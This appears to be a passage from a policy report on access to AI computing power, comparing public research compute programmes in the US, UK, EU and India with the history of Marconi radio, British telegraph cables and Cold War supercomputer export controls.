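Britain gives government priorities more weight. It limits its largest awards to fields such as nuclear fusion, medical research and materials science. In another call, with a budget of 2 million GPU-hours, UKRI was "particularly keen" on projects that served the government's five missions, which included economic growth and clean energy. This makes it easier to explain the machine's purpose to taxpayers, but a linguist with an excellent project on endangered languages may not qualify for a large award. Peer review is more open to unusual subjects, but it favours established teams because reviewers take experience into account.

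*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* reports that NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025 (Antypas (2025)). At most about 58% of requests had been approved, although some may still have been waiting for a decision. This rate doesn't measure how many hours the successful applicants got, which Canada does publish for its own national competition. In 2025 Canada awarded 84% of the ordinary computing time that applicants requested but only 31% of the GPU time (Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025)).

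Well-resourced universities get most of the time on America's shared research computers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that universities in the most research-intensive category had about 71% of the users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Those universities also employ many of the people who do this kind of research, so their share doesn't prove that reviewers are unfair. But a good application needs test runs and a detailed estimate of the computing required, which are much easier to produce with a local cluster and support staff. NAIRR's starter award lets applicants do these tests on a public machine.

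A researcher's own university can also delay the use of an award. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic access programmes, including NAIRR. Six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether people used what they received. Lavinda also asked one American university for permission to use an AI workspace that a company had awarded, and had not received a decision after 18 days. One slow reply is weak evidence about universities in general, but programmes that count only awards would not detect such delays.

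### Free hours, subsidised prices and reserved time

The American and British programmes are free for researchers, and EuroHPC's AI Factories are free for small AI companies. In India, 50,000 GPU-hours at the subsidised price would cost ₹3.25 million, or about $35,000. A price gives applicants a reason not to ask for more than they need, but it can also keep out a student or small laboratory with no budget.

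Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reported that in early 2026 India's portal had about 40,000 GPUs and just over 300 users, and that only 15,114 of the GPUs were in use. It suggested that bureaucratic hurdles were to blame for the low use. The price users still have to pay may be another reason. The government was nevertheless planning to add 25,000 more GPUs, which would do little for users who can't get through the application process.

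India publishes a good deal about who benefits. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* is a public register with columns for each applicant's name, chips, supplier and subsidy. The subsidies allocated total ₹13.26 billion, or roughly $145 million.

EuroHPC sets aside up to 30% of its share of computing time for industrial innovation. Start-ups that have won a major EU innovation award skip the evaluation and get priority, according to Adra (2025), an association for the AI and robotics industry. Without a reserve, young companies would have to compete for time with professors who have long publication lists. When a machine is full, though, the reserve leaves less time for scientists.

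NAIRR has no similar reserve for AI safety research. One of its focus areas includes interpretability, security and trust, which helps safety projects in review, but they still compete with all other projects for computing hours.

### Donated credits

NAIRR depends heavily on gifts from companies. By the end of March 2025, 266 projects had resources from government agencies and 172 had them from industry, with some using both. The cloud company Voltage Park promised a million H100-hours (NSF), equal to 114 chips running for a year. That is a useful addition to the programme's 1,360 comparable shared chips.

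Companies can also stop contributing computing resources. NAIRR's guides listed cloud services from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause" in September 2025 and again in January 2026, without giving a reason. A researcher whose project depended on one of these services would have had to redesign it for another machine.

Even without a pause, donated access tends to be short. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) found that none of the programmes used by African AI evaluation projects offered long-term access that renewed automatically. Amazon's research credits, for instance, last 12 months, after which researchers have to compete for them again.

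A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a model made by a company that donates computing credits may worry about the next round of credits, even if the company would never punish criticism. NAIRR lets applicants who want only government resources hide their proposals from the private partners. This protects a team that can work with open-weight models on a public machine, but not a team that needs access to the company's closed model.

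### Ostrom's principles applied to NAIRR

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed together for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described eight principles that the long-lasting systems tended to share. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarises these principles, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies them to shared AI resources, including compute. The table applies them to NAIRR, based on its plans and guidance for applicants.

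| Principle | NAIRR | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Eligible US organisations get a set amount for a set time | Yes |
| Rules that suit local conditions | A committee matches each project to a suitable machine | Mostly |
| Users help to make the rules | NSF makes them, and users can give feedback | Mostly not |
| Monitors answer to the users | Users have to report, but to the programme | Partly |
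| Penalties that grow with the offence | The guidance describes none | Apparently not |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | There are help tickets and office hours, but the guidance mentions no appeal | Partly |
| Authorities respect users' right to govern themselves | Users do not govern the resource | No |
| Several layers of organisation | Computing centres run the machines under a national programme | Yes |

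NAIRR does worst on the principles that give users power. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) gives a strong version of the third principle, that the people affected by the rules must set them. NSF has given the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre, which will set up a user forum (Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). A forum can advise NSF, but NSF doesn't have to follow the advice. NAIRR is therefore more a public service for researchers than a commons that they run.

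That may matter less than it would for a fishery. Overfishing leaves fewer fish for the next year, but a GPU is just as useful after a long calculation, and any hour it sits idle is lost. The bigger danger for NAIRR is that its funders stop replacing old machines. In 2024 CSET estimated the pilot's initial capacity at about 5,000 H100 equivalents, but 87.5% of this came from Summit, a supercomputer due to close that October. The $35 million for the operations centre cannot be spent on new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Self-government would not solve this, though organised users might be better at lobbying Congress.

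### The New Delhi summit

All four programmes mainly serve people within their own borders or, in Europe's case, within a group of countries. In February 2026, about 90 governments and international organisations endorsed a declaration at an international AI summit in New Delhi. The declaration took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources.

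The charter is not binding, so no country has to contribute chips to an international pool. It is unclear whether the charter has led any countries to share compute. Sharing could have started with India's own portal, which had thousands of idle GPUs that month, but a researcher in Nepal or Kenya would have trouble registering without an Indian digital identity.

### Public machines with imported chips

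A public computer protects its users from some of the gatekeepers described in earlier sections. An American cloud company can't close a Bristol student's account on Isambard-AI, because the University of Bristol operates the machine. Users in India have less of this protection, because private companies own the chips and the government mainly controls the subsidy and the contract.

All four programmes depend on American chip designers and Taiwan's TSMC. India's IT ministry has acknowledged that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country" (Digital India). BIS introduced chip licences for five countries in November 2026. India was not among them, but the US government could add it later.

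Europe's gigafactories would increase this dependence at first. The tender conditions cover sovereignty and autonomy, and could ensure that Europeans own and operate the facilities. But no European company can yet supply 100,000 chips that compete with Nvidia's. Under the abandoned Diffusion Rule, a gigafactory in Poland with 100,000 H100s would have needed twice the country's basic three-year quota, unless its operator had special authorisation from the US government.

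The US supercomputer Summit lasted about six years. If the United States stopped selling AI chips to Britain tomorrow, by the early 2030s Britain would probably have a public computer that was free to use but too old for much of the research people wanted to do on it.

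## Marconi's radio stations and Britain's telegraph cables, 1897–1914

Before the First World War, British companies ran two communications networks that much of the world depended on: Guglielmo Marconi's radio stations for ships and the telegraph cables on the seabed. Marconi's company refused to exchange ordinary messages with its rivals' customers until governments required it to by treaty. In August 1914 the British government cut Germany's cables, which no treaty prohibited.

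### A monopoly on open airwaves

Marconi formed his company in London in 1897 and began fitting out merchant ships a few years later. He leased the radio sets instead of selling them, and he supplied the operators. Leasing probably kept the company clear of the Post Office's legal monopoly on carrying telegrams for payment. It also meant the operators took their orders from the company, which told them to exchange messages only with other Marconi stations, except in an emergency.

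Nobody owned the airwaves, so a rival could put up a mast and start transmitting, but it would struggle to find anyone to communicate with. Suppose a shipowner in 1902 was choosing between a German set and an equally good Marconi set, and Marconi owned nine of the ten shore stations on the ship's route. The German set would reach one station and the Marconi set nine. Each shipowner who chose Marconi gave the next one another reason to do the same, and a rival had to pay for a chain of shore stations before it had many ships to use them.

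The barrier between early radio systems was mostly commercial, because they could usually receive each other's signals. The American delegation reported that the US Navy was using eight of them together by 1906 (Tower, 1906, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*).

Marconi's company said that its rivals infringed its patents and had no right to profit from stations it had built at great expense. Large customers accepted its terms. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, spent £45,000 testing other systems before signing a 14-year agreement, according to speeches in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 December 1906 vol 167 cc1290-328* (1906).

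### The Berlin conferences

In March 1902 Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the Kaiser's brother, was sailing home from the United States on the liner *Deutschland*. He tried to radio his thanks to President Roosevelt, but the Marconi station at Nantucket would not take the message because the ship had a German radio set. Germany called an international conference in Berlin the following year, and most of the countries attending agreed in principle that coastal stations should serve every ship.

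Britain held back from the agreement. Its postmaster-general, Sydney Buxton, later said that the agreement had been premature and that Britain had no law to enforce it, according to conference minutes held by the National Library of New Zealand (1907). Parliament passed such a law in 1904, requiring radio stations to have a licence. To get one, Marconi's company promised to accept messages from rival systems if Britain ever joined a convention that required this.

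The second Berlin conference met in October 1906. Article 3 of its convention required coastal stations and ships to exchange messages "without distinction" of the radio system they used. Britain and Italy had contracts with Marconi that conflicted with this, so the conference let governments exempt particular coastal stations if they opened others to serve the same area. Italy postponed ratification until its contracts ended or it could renegotiate them.

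The Americans also wanted to require ships to connect with one another. A British delegate promised to fight them "tooth and nail", then offered to accept the requirement for messages about saving life and property. The Americans refused. The conference put their proposal into a separate agreement, which 21 of the 27 signatories to the convention accepted. Britain, Italy and Japan were among the six that did not.

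The convention dealt with several practical objections to sharing a network:

- A coastal station could charge for each word, up to an agreed maximum, so its owner did not have to serve rivals' customers for free.
- Stations had to avoid interfering with each other as far as possible, and to give distress calls absolute priority.
- Naval and military stations were exempt from the duty to connect.
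- An inventor could introduce a system that was unable to communicate with others, but only if this followed from how it worked. Adding a device just to block rivals was forbidden.

### Britain's fight over ratification

Sir Edward Sassoon, a Conservative MP, led the opposition in Parliament. He argued that Britain had the best radio network in the world and would be giving away a naval and commercial advantage. He found some support for this in German newspapers, quoting one that said nearly every other power had a pressing interest in seeing the British service fall, so the campaign for open access was also a campaign for German manufacturers.

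A parliamentary committee heard 18 witnesses and was divided. In its report, partly reproduced in Papers Past (1907), the committee concluded that staying out would be "seriously detrimental" to national and public interests. Sassoon forced another debate, recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 30 July 1907 vol 179 cc841-58* (1907).

Stephen Gwynn, an Irish MP, made the best technical objection in that debate. The new regulations confined ordinary traffic between ships and the shore to two wavelengths, 300 and 600 metres. If three ships near the same station transmitted at once, at least two would have to share a wavelength, and their signals would interfere. Letting ships choose their wavelengths freely would be like giving each its own wire. Gwynn also thought it unfair to let rivals use an organisation that Marconi's company had raised £750,000 to build.

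The war secretary, Richard Haldane, replied that the company had already agreed to all this in its 1904 licence. That answered the complaint about fairness reasonably well, particularly as the company would be paid for each message, but not the complaint about crowding. Haldane could also cite the Admiralty's support for ratification, although some MPs thought the monopoly was a military asset.

Sassoon lost the debate. Britain deposited its ratification on 30 June 1908, the day before the convention took effect, according to the UK Treaty Series' *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909). The United States, which had pushed hardest for the duty to connect, did not ratify until 1912.

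In July 1912 a conference in London extended the duty to messages between ships (UK Treaty Series, 1913), this time with little opposition. The *Titanic* had sunk in April, but Marconi's refusals had not caused the deaths, since both the *Titanic* and the *Californian*, a nearby ship whose only operator was asleep, carried Marconi sets. The disaster mainly led to rules on keeping watch. Marconi's company also had less to gain from refusing by then, because in 1911 it had formed a joint business with its main German rival to serve German ships.

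The company remained very large. In 1912 its American subsidiary took over a bankrupt competitor and became the dominant radio business in the United States. The duty to connect stopped Marconi from shutting people out, but they still had few other companies to choose from.

### Britain's hold on the cables

In 1892 about two-thirds of the world's submarine cables, by length, were British, and private British firms owned nearly all of them, according to Headrick and Griset's *Submarine Telegraph Cables* (2001). The historian Jorma Ahvenainen puts the British or British-owned share at about 80% until the First World War. His higher figure may include cables that British investors owned through foreign companies.

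British firms also controlled much of what a competitor needed. The best insulator for cables in cold seawater was gutta-percha, a latex from trees in South-East Asia. In 1864 the main British gutta-percha company merged with a leading cable maker to form Telegraph Construction and Maintenance, which made two-thirds of the cables laid in the nineteenth century and nearly half of those laid afterwards. Cables also broke often, and ships were needed to repair them. British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 cable ships in 1896, according to ZME Science. A country with its own cable could therefore still depend on British firms to make or repair it.

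### What an independent line cost

Germany spent about a decade trying to reach America by telegraph without going through Britain. In the 1890s the British government turned down a German request, citing an agreement about traffic between the two countries. Headrick and Griset say Britain's real aim was to prevent the Azores from becoming a rival hub for Atlantic cables.

A German company finally opened a line to New York through the Azores in 1900. The company needed permission from Portugal and the United States, and Telegraph Construction and Maintenance made the cable. The German state promised to pay the company 1.4 million marks a year for 40 years, 56 million in all, according to the company handbook *Telegraphen-Gesellschaften*. In return, the state received the first 1.7 million marks of each year's revenue, so it could recover its payments if the line was busy enough.

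Germany had its own factory and cable ships for the second cable, which opened in 1904 and cost 20 million marks, then about £1 million. German companies also laid lines in the Pacific and, by 1911, to South America. France had bought the company that held the rights to the route from Africa to Brazil, which let it hold up the South American line for years, according to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications' *German Cable Companies*.

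Even Britain paid extra for security. In 1902 it joined Canada, Australia and New Zealand in completing a cable across the Pacific, so that messages could go round the world without passing through foreign territory. An MP said in 1906 that the cable was losing £90,000 a year.

The handbook, from about 1913, told German investors that they no longer needed to fear an interruption of traffic with America. If one of the two cables broke, the other could carry the messages, but both ran through the English Channel.

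### August 1914

A British defence committee decided in 1912 to cut Germany's cables at the start of any war, according to a history published by the US Department of Defense. Shortly before two in the morning on 5 August 1914, a few hours after Britain declared war, the Post Office ship *Alert* left Dover. It dragged a hook along the seabed, pulled up the German cables and cut them. By later that morning, Germany had lost almost all its overseas telegraph links, according to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*.

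Germany got no warning and had no court to go to. An 1884 treaty protected submarine cables in peacetime but expressly left countries at war free to act as they wished.

Germany could not do the same to Britain. An enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and five to isolate South Africa, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford. German cruisers raided two island cable stations in 1914, but Britain had other routes and repair ships. In 1917 British crews diverted parts of the two German Atlantic cables to Cornwall and Nova Scotia for their own use.

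Neutral countries could still use the cables, but their messages were no longer private. An American exporter writing to a customer in Sweden normally had to use a line through Britain, where a censor could read the message and stop it. Britain had 180 censors at home, who handled 50,000 messages a day, and another 400 at 120 stations overseas. At first it required private telegrams to be in plain English or French, and people sent them at their own risk. The legal basis for this censorship was an 1875 telegraph convention, which let a government stop any private message it considered dangerous to the state.

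Germany's substitutes also ran through other countries' networks. It could use radio, but the British could listen. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram secretly offering American territory to Mexico, using a diplomatic line that the United States had lent Germany. The line passed through Britain, whose codebreakers read the telegram. The offer helped bring the United States into the war. Britain thus had both of the powers that Farrell and Newman describe, to cut off a rival's communications and to spy on them.

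### Whether a duty to connect would work for compute

The radio treaties worked because Marconi's company lost little by obeying them. A 20-word telegram might occupy a coastal station for two minutes, and the sender paid for it. The company was refusing rivals' customers to sell more of its own radio sets, and governments that wanted this to end could make serving those customers a condition of its licence.

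None of this applied to the cables in wartime. Britain wanted to harm Germany, so no payment would have persuaded it otherwise, and only the British government could have ordered British cable companies to serve Germany. The radio convention would not have helped either, because it incorporated the clauses of the 1875 convention that let governments stop messages or suspend service.

Cables were also more limited than radio. A British study in 1917 found that the transatlantic cables, many of them damaged, could carry about 1.2 million words a week in each direction, according to War on the Rocks' *Trans-Atlantic Bandwidth*. That is only about 120 words a minute across all the cables, so in a busy hour one sender's long message delayed everyone else's.

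In this respect compute is much closer to the cables. The problem is worse with compute because customers rent chips for months or years. If a cloud company has rented out all 10,000 of its H100s and a law makes it accept a university that needs 1,000, other customers must give up a tenth of the chips. The law would have to say which customers, and at what price. A duty to connect then becomes a rationing system like those of the public research computers, except that the chips belong to the cloud company. The company could buy more chips, but that takes time and depends on Nvidia having some to sell.

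A duty to serve could still work where lack of capacity isn't the reason for the refusal. Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned companies that were willing to pay, and Microsoft suspended Nayara's email because of sanctions. Serving one more customer in such cases costs little, as it did for a coastal station. But both companies gave legal or security reasons, and the telegraph and radio treaties left such reasons to governments. The closest modern equivalent of Marconi's rule would be a cloud company that made its service incompatible with others just to keep customers from leaving, and the EU's Data Act already deals with part of that problem.

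American export controls resemble the cable case more closely, because a government is refusing access for security reasons and the companies have to obey. Germany's experience suggests that a country trying to escape such controls should check every point where another state could intervene. Germany had its own company, factory and ships, but still sent its cables past Dover. Chips that a country owns and has already installed at home would keep running, though, whereas Germany's cables went dead as soon as the *Alert* cut them.

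## Supercomputer export controls in the Cold War and after

Western governments were licensing exports of computing power decades before anyone trained a large AI model. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States kept a fast computer from the Soviet Union and sold India a smaller one than it wanted, under supervision. In the eight years to 2002, the United States raised its performance limit for export controls almost a thousandfold because ordinary machines had improved so much.

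### CoCom and its measure of speed

The Western allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to stop their exports from strengthening the Soviet bloc's armed forces. It met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. Members agreed on common lists of controlled goods, enforced them through their own laws, and could block each other's requests for exceptions. In the United States, the Commerce Department issued export licences under the Export Administration Act.

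Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed a licence. Personal computers made this unworkable, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them through many shops. The US Commerce Department began exempting them in January 1985 and concentrated on the fastest machines. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford study that the department paid for, officials at first kept an unpublished list of about ten such machines and added any new model that could do more than 100 million calculations a second. In 1990 CoCom adopted a formula called composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

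Like TPP, this formula combined a machine's peak speed with the length of the numbers it handled. It multiplied the speed by

1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96)

so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds. Under TPP, a 32-bit operation counts as half a 64-bit one. Both measures describe the hardware on paper and say little about how well it runs a real program.

### The Soviet weather computer

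The Soviet Union spent three years trying to buy a Cyber 76, a $13 million computer made by the American company Control Data. Soviet officials said they wanted it for a United Nations weather-forecasting programme. According to Time, Control Data promised that its own technicians would tend the machine and that the software would raise an alarm if anyone tried to change the computer's task.

The Defense Department still objected. A related model, the Cyber 74, was helping the Pentagon and the National Security Agency read satellite data, break codes and track submarines. *Computer Technology*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, says that 309 members of Congress asked President Carter to stop the sale. Carter had favoured it at first, but in 1977 the Commerce Department refused the licence.

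The Soviet Union could not easily build a substitute for American supercomputers. It spent about $10 billion on its computer industry between 1970 and 1975, but its chips were poor. The most powerful Soviet machine to go into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, combined ten processors to reach 94 million calculations a second. The American Cray-1, released in 1976, had a peak of 160 million.

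Goodman and colleagues consider the Cold War controls effective, and found few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. The Soviet lag in supercomputing doesn't prove that the controls worked, since weak electronics would have held Soviet designers back anyway, but the controls did deny them the obvious alternative of buying Western machines. By 1990 relations had improved enough for Washington to license six Control Data mainframes for Soviet work on reactor safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990).

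### India's Cray

India also wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. A fast machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Slower ones took more than 150 hours, by which time over half of the ten days had passed.

The Indian government asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. American officials worried because India bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The two sides spent a year arguing over supervision. The United States wanted Americans to operate the machine and make surprise inspections, which India saw as infringing its sovereignty. By December 1986 the Americans had reportedly dropped both demands.

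In October 1987 India settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, priced at $20 million. Cray had previously sold that model only to Western allies and an oil company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister, Natwar Singh, assured India's upper house that the two models had identical processors (Rajya Sabha, 1987). The United States had therefore restricted the amount of computing power India got rather than the type of technology. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi accepted the offer in a letter to President Reagan and said he hoped for a quick upgrade (National Security Archive, 1987).

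The governments kept the details of the safeguards secret, but other sources give the outline:

- **Who could log in:** The U.S. State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985) shows that every American supercomputer sold abroad came with a ban on access by nationals of the countries CoCom targeted. At the time this included China.
- **What could run:** The Cray was for weather and agricultural research. It was off limits for space and nuclear work, according to Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*.
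- **Who watched:** The same article says the machine was under direct US security until 1994. This is hard to square with the reported American concessions of 1986, unless the Americans kept watch without operating the machine.

Later US safeguard plans allowed a supplier to supervise a buyer closely. Software had to log each user's activity, guards had to monitor the computer day and night, and security staff had to inspect programs when necessary to check that they complied with the licence. American officials could visit at short notice and examine the records.

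The limits in Delhi had some effect. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites an Indian press report that Indian engineers were refused use of the Cray in 1992 for urgent calculations on a fighter aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The United States was itself cooperating on India's Light Combat Aircraft, and Gandhi had told Reagan in the letter accepting the Cray that he was satisfied with the project's progress.

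A second purchase fell through after US officials argued for two years about safeguards for the machine. Cray had already built the $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore when India gave up in December 1992. It stayed in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where the company used it to test spare parts because nobody else wanted technology that was by then 11 years old.

### Param

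By then India had its own supercomputer, the Param. The government had given its Centre for Development of Advanced Computing $10 million, about the price of the Bangalore Cray, and the engineers had a working machine within three years. They had no domestic chip industry, so they used chips on general sale, linking Intel processors with transputers, British chips designed to be joined together.

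Auerbach reported that the latest Param in 1993 had up to 256 processors and was 28 times more powerful than the Bangalore Cray. This probably compares theoretical peaks. A 64-processor Param had a peak of 1.5 billion calculations a second, so 256 processors would reach about 6 billion, while one X-MP processor managed a little over 0.2 billion. Programs rarely got close to the peak on machines with hundreds of small processors, because the work had to be divided among the processors, which kept waiting for each other's results. The Param was also far weaker than the best Crays of its day, but it cost about $350,000.

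Another Indian laboratory claimed that its Flosolver machine matched the weather service's Cray at a fortieth of the price. Officials took the claim seriously enough to ask for a Flosolver as a standby, according to Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994).

American critics of the controls blamed them for creating a competitor. A Cray executive told Auerbach that India now had no reason to buy from her company. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, thought the Param proved the policy right, because India had been forced to build its own machine without American help.

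The Param was on the market by 1991, more than a year before India gave up on the Bangalore Cray, so the failure of that sale can't have caused it. The smaller machine and the strict conditions of 1987 are more likely causes. Goodman and colleagues mention both those conditions and the high price of foreign supercomputers. Indian engineers had built a small parallel computer in 1986, before the Cray agreement, and half a dozen institutes later worked on larger ones. Western companies were also moving to parallel designs because mass-produced processors were cheap. India would probably have built something like the Param without the controls, though later and with less money.

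Digital Equipment Corporation eventually shipped the Bangalore institute an American supercomputer in 1996, according to US officials cited in the Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

### Why Washington needed Japan

In the early 1980s, Japanese companies began making supercomputers as fast as American ones. If the United States blocked a sale, the buyer could get a machine from Japan instead, and American companies would lose the revenue. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the only countries making supercomputers, therefore agreed to coordinate their exports.

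India tested the agreement two years later by showing interest in a Japanese computer during its dispute with Washington. The United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale, but within weeks Washington complained that the Japanese weren't following them. A Japanese offer with looser safeguards would have made it very hard for the Americans to insist on theirs.

The arrangement also had drawbacks for manufacturers, because neither government published the terms. Companies couldn't tell why officials treated a particular sale as they did, and American firms suspected that their Japanese rivals were treated more leniently. In 1991 the governments replaced the list of models with a limit of 195 Mtops and gave each other 30 days to review licence applications. They had to consult before any sale to a country of concern, such as one that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation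 Treaty, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1991). European firms, which were not party to the arrangement, were about to enter the market.

Each supplier could also delay loosening the controls. In 1993 the United States wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 Mtops, but Japan would agree only to 1,500. Two years later, State Department officials proposed ending the arrangement unless Japan loosened its controls, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, an advocacy article.

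Japan's strictness also caused trouble inside the United States. By August 1985 Japan had refused about three dozen visas to keep people from CoCom's target countries away from its supercomputers. American universities had no such rule, and Soviet-bloc scientists had already spent hundreds of hours on US machines. The State Department wanted a matching policy at home. According to its papers, there were only 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide outside the Defense Department, 65 of them in the United States, but the National Science Foundation said it was not feasible to guard all the remote terminals people used to reach them. Any customer could rent time on two of the private machines.

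### How the limits rose

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, coordinates lists of sensitive goods but gives no member a veto over another's sales. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence. The third tier, which included China, India and Russia, had a lower performance limit for military buyers than for civilian ones.

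The table shows the American limits. From 1996 onwards, these are the limits for the third tier. The later figures come from GAO, the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) and the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called.

| Date | Limit in Mtops |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
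| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The rise from 2,000 to 190,000 is a factor of 95, or about 6.6 doublings in 72 months:

72 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 11 months per doubling

But 2,000 was only the military limit, and the government merged the two limits in 2000. Starting from the civilian limit of 7,000 gives a factor of 27, or about 4.8 doublings:

72 ÷ 4.8 = 15 months per doubling

The pace was also uneven. The civilian limit rose fourfold, to 28,000, in 55 months, doubling about every 27 months. From August 2000 it rose nearly sevenfold in 17 months, doubling about every six months. Computers did not start improving four times as fast then, so the last increases must partly reflect catching up, lobbying or a change in policy.

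Technology clearly drove much of the rise, though. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops. A machine that would have needed a licence for export to a Chinese military laboratory in 1996 was on sale in ordinary shops eight years later. Even the 2002 limit converts to a TPP of only about 12, a millionth of the 12 million that BIS now allows Chinese customers to rent in one data centre without a licence.

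### The Stanford test of controllability

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace the arguments over each new limit with a method. They started from three conditions. There must be important military tasks that need a very fast computer, hostile countries must be able to do those tasks, and governments must be able to control the computers. If any condition fails, the policy has no purpose or doesn't work.

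The lowest sensible export limit is the speed of the best computer that a hostile country can get anyway, either by making it or by buying one that governments can't track. The highest is just below the speed needed for the least demanding military task above that level. The lowest sensible limit rises as computers improve, while the speed needed for any given task tends to fall because programmers find more efficient methods. Once the two meet, controlling the hardware no longer prevents the task.

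A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap and old enough for owners to resell, if the maker sells it through dealers, if many exist, and if buyers can upgrade it themselves. Companies told the researchers that they began to lose track of machines once between 200 and several thousand were in use. Silicon Graphics' Challenge series was one of the hardest cases. A customer could legally buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars and later add processor boards without the company knowing.

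The study put the lowest limit governments could enforce at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995, rising to about 7,500 by 1997. Important military tasks began at around 7,000, which left only a narrow range for a limit. The civilian limit of 7,000 fits this analysis well. The military limit of 2,000 was far below the study's minimum, and officials could not later explain to auditors how they had chosen it.

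Clustering made the problem worse because anyone could connect ordinary workstations with standard cables and free software, and about 16 of them could match a much more expensive machine on many tasks. Clusters worked best when each computer could work alone for a long time, as in analysing separate images. In weather forecasting, each part of the atmosphere affects its neighbours, so the computers had to keep exchanging data, and the slow cables delayed them. The researchers therefore based their lower bound on single machines, although they knew that a cluster could sometimes do more.

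Three years later, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) found the controls still viable but much weaker. It was getting hard to find an important task that hostile countries would pursue and that needed a computer fast enough for governments to still control.

### What the auditors found

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the first Stanford study for calling computers uncontrollable without evidence or an estimate of what control would cost. It also found that foreign companies were not supplying restricted countries freely. Subsidiaries of American firms dominated the market abroad, and Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones. These findings don't fully answer the study, which was mainly concerned with American machines reaching restricted countries through dealers and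 resale. But when GAO asked agencies for cases in which a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer, they provided none.

The looser rules of 1996 quickly cut the number of computer licences Commerce issued, from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was military, often without the information that intelligence agencies had. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine. American inspectors could verify a computer's location but not how it was used, and China did not always let them visit.

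The government justified the 190,000 limit by predicting that ten companies would sell machines that fast in early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making them. The prediction had come from the industry, and Commerce had not checked it with a formal study. The State Department replied that clusters had made control ineffective, but a Defense Department analysis from the previous October had concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. Both claims could be true for different tasks. At the end of 2002 the other Wassenaar members agreed to the same limit, and BIS put it into its general rules a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003)).

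### What is different about AI chips

India could build the Param because the United States controlled exports of finished computers but not of the processors inside them. Today's controls apply to the chips themselves, so an Indian team that wanted to do the same would have to design an AI chip and find a factory to make it. The foreign direct product rule gives the US government authority over advanced chips made at TSMC, so the government depends less on voluntary cooperation than it did with Japan in 1984. China is the main exception because it has its own chipmakers.

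On most of the Stanford criteria, though, AI chips look harder to control than the Challenge computers did. They are small and valuable, and server makers and dealers resell them. Nvidia sells millions a year, whereas companies in 1995 were already losing track of a few thousand machines. The study would have predicted the smuggling described earlier.

The scale of AI training makes up for some of this. A weapons designer in 1995 might have needed one good computer, or 16 workstations. A developer training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of chips, very fast links between them, and enough electricity for a town. Smuggling that many chips requires a large business, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. Clustering no longer gets round the controls in the same way, because BIS now counts the whole cluster.

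The limits can still become outdated. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the main threshold BIS set a year later. The largest training runs keep growing, but the compute needed to reach any given level of ability falls as methods improve, as it did for the military tasks of the 1990s. A limit that prevents a country from building the newest models may therefore soon fail to stop it from building models as capable as last year's.

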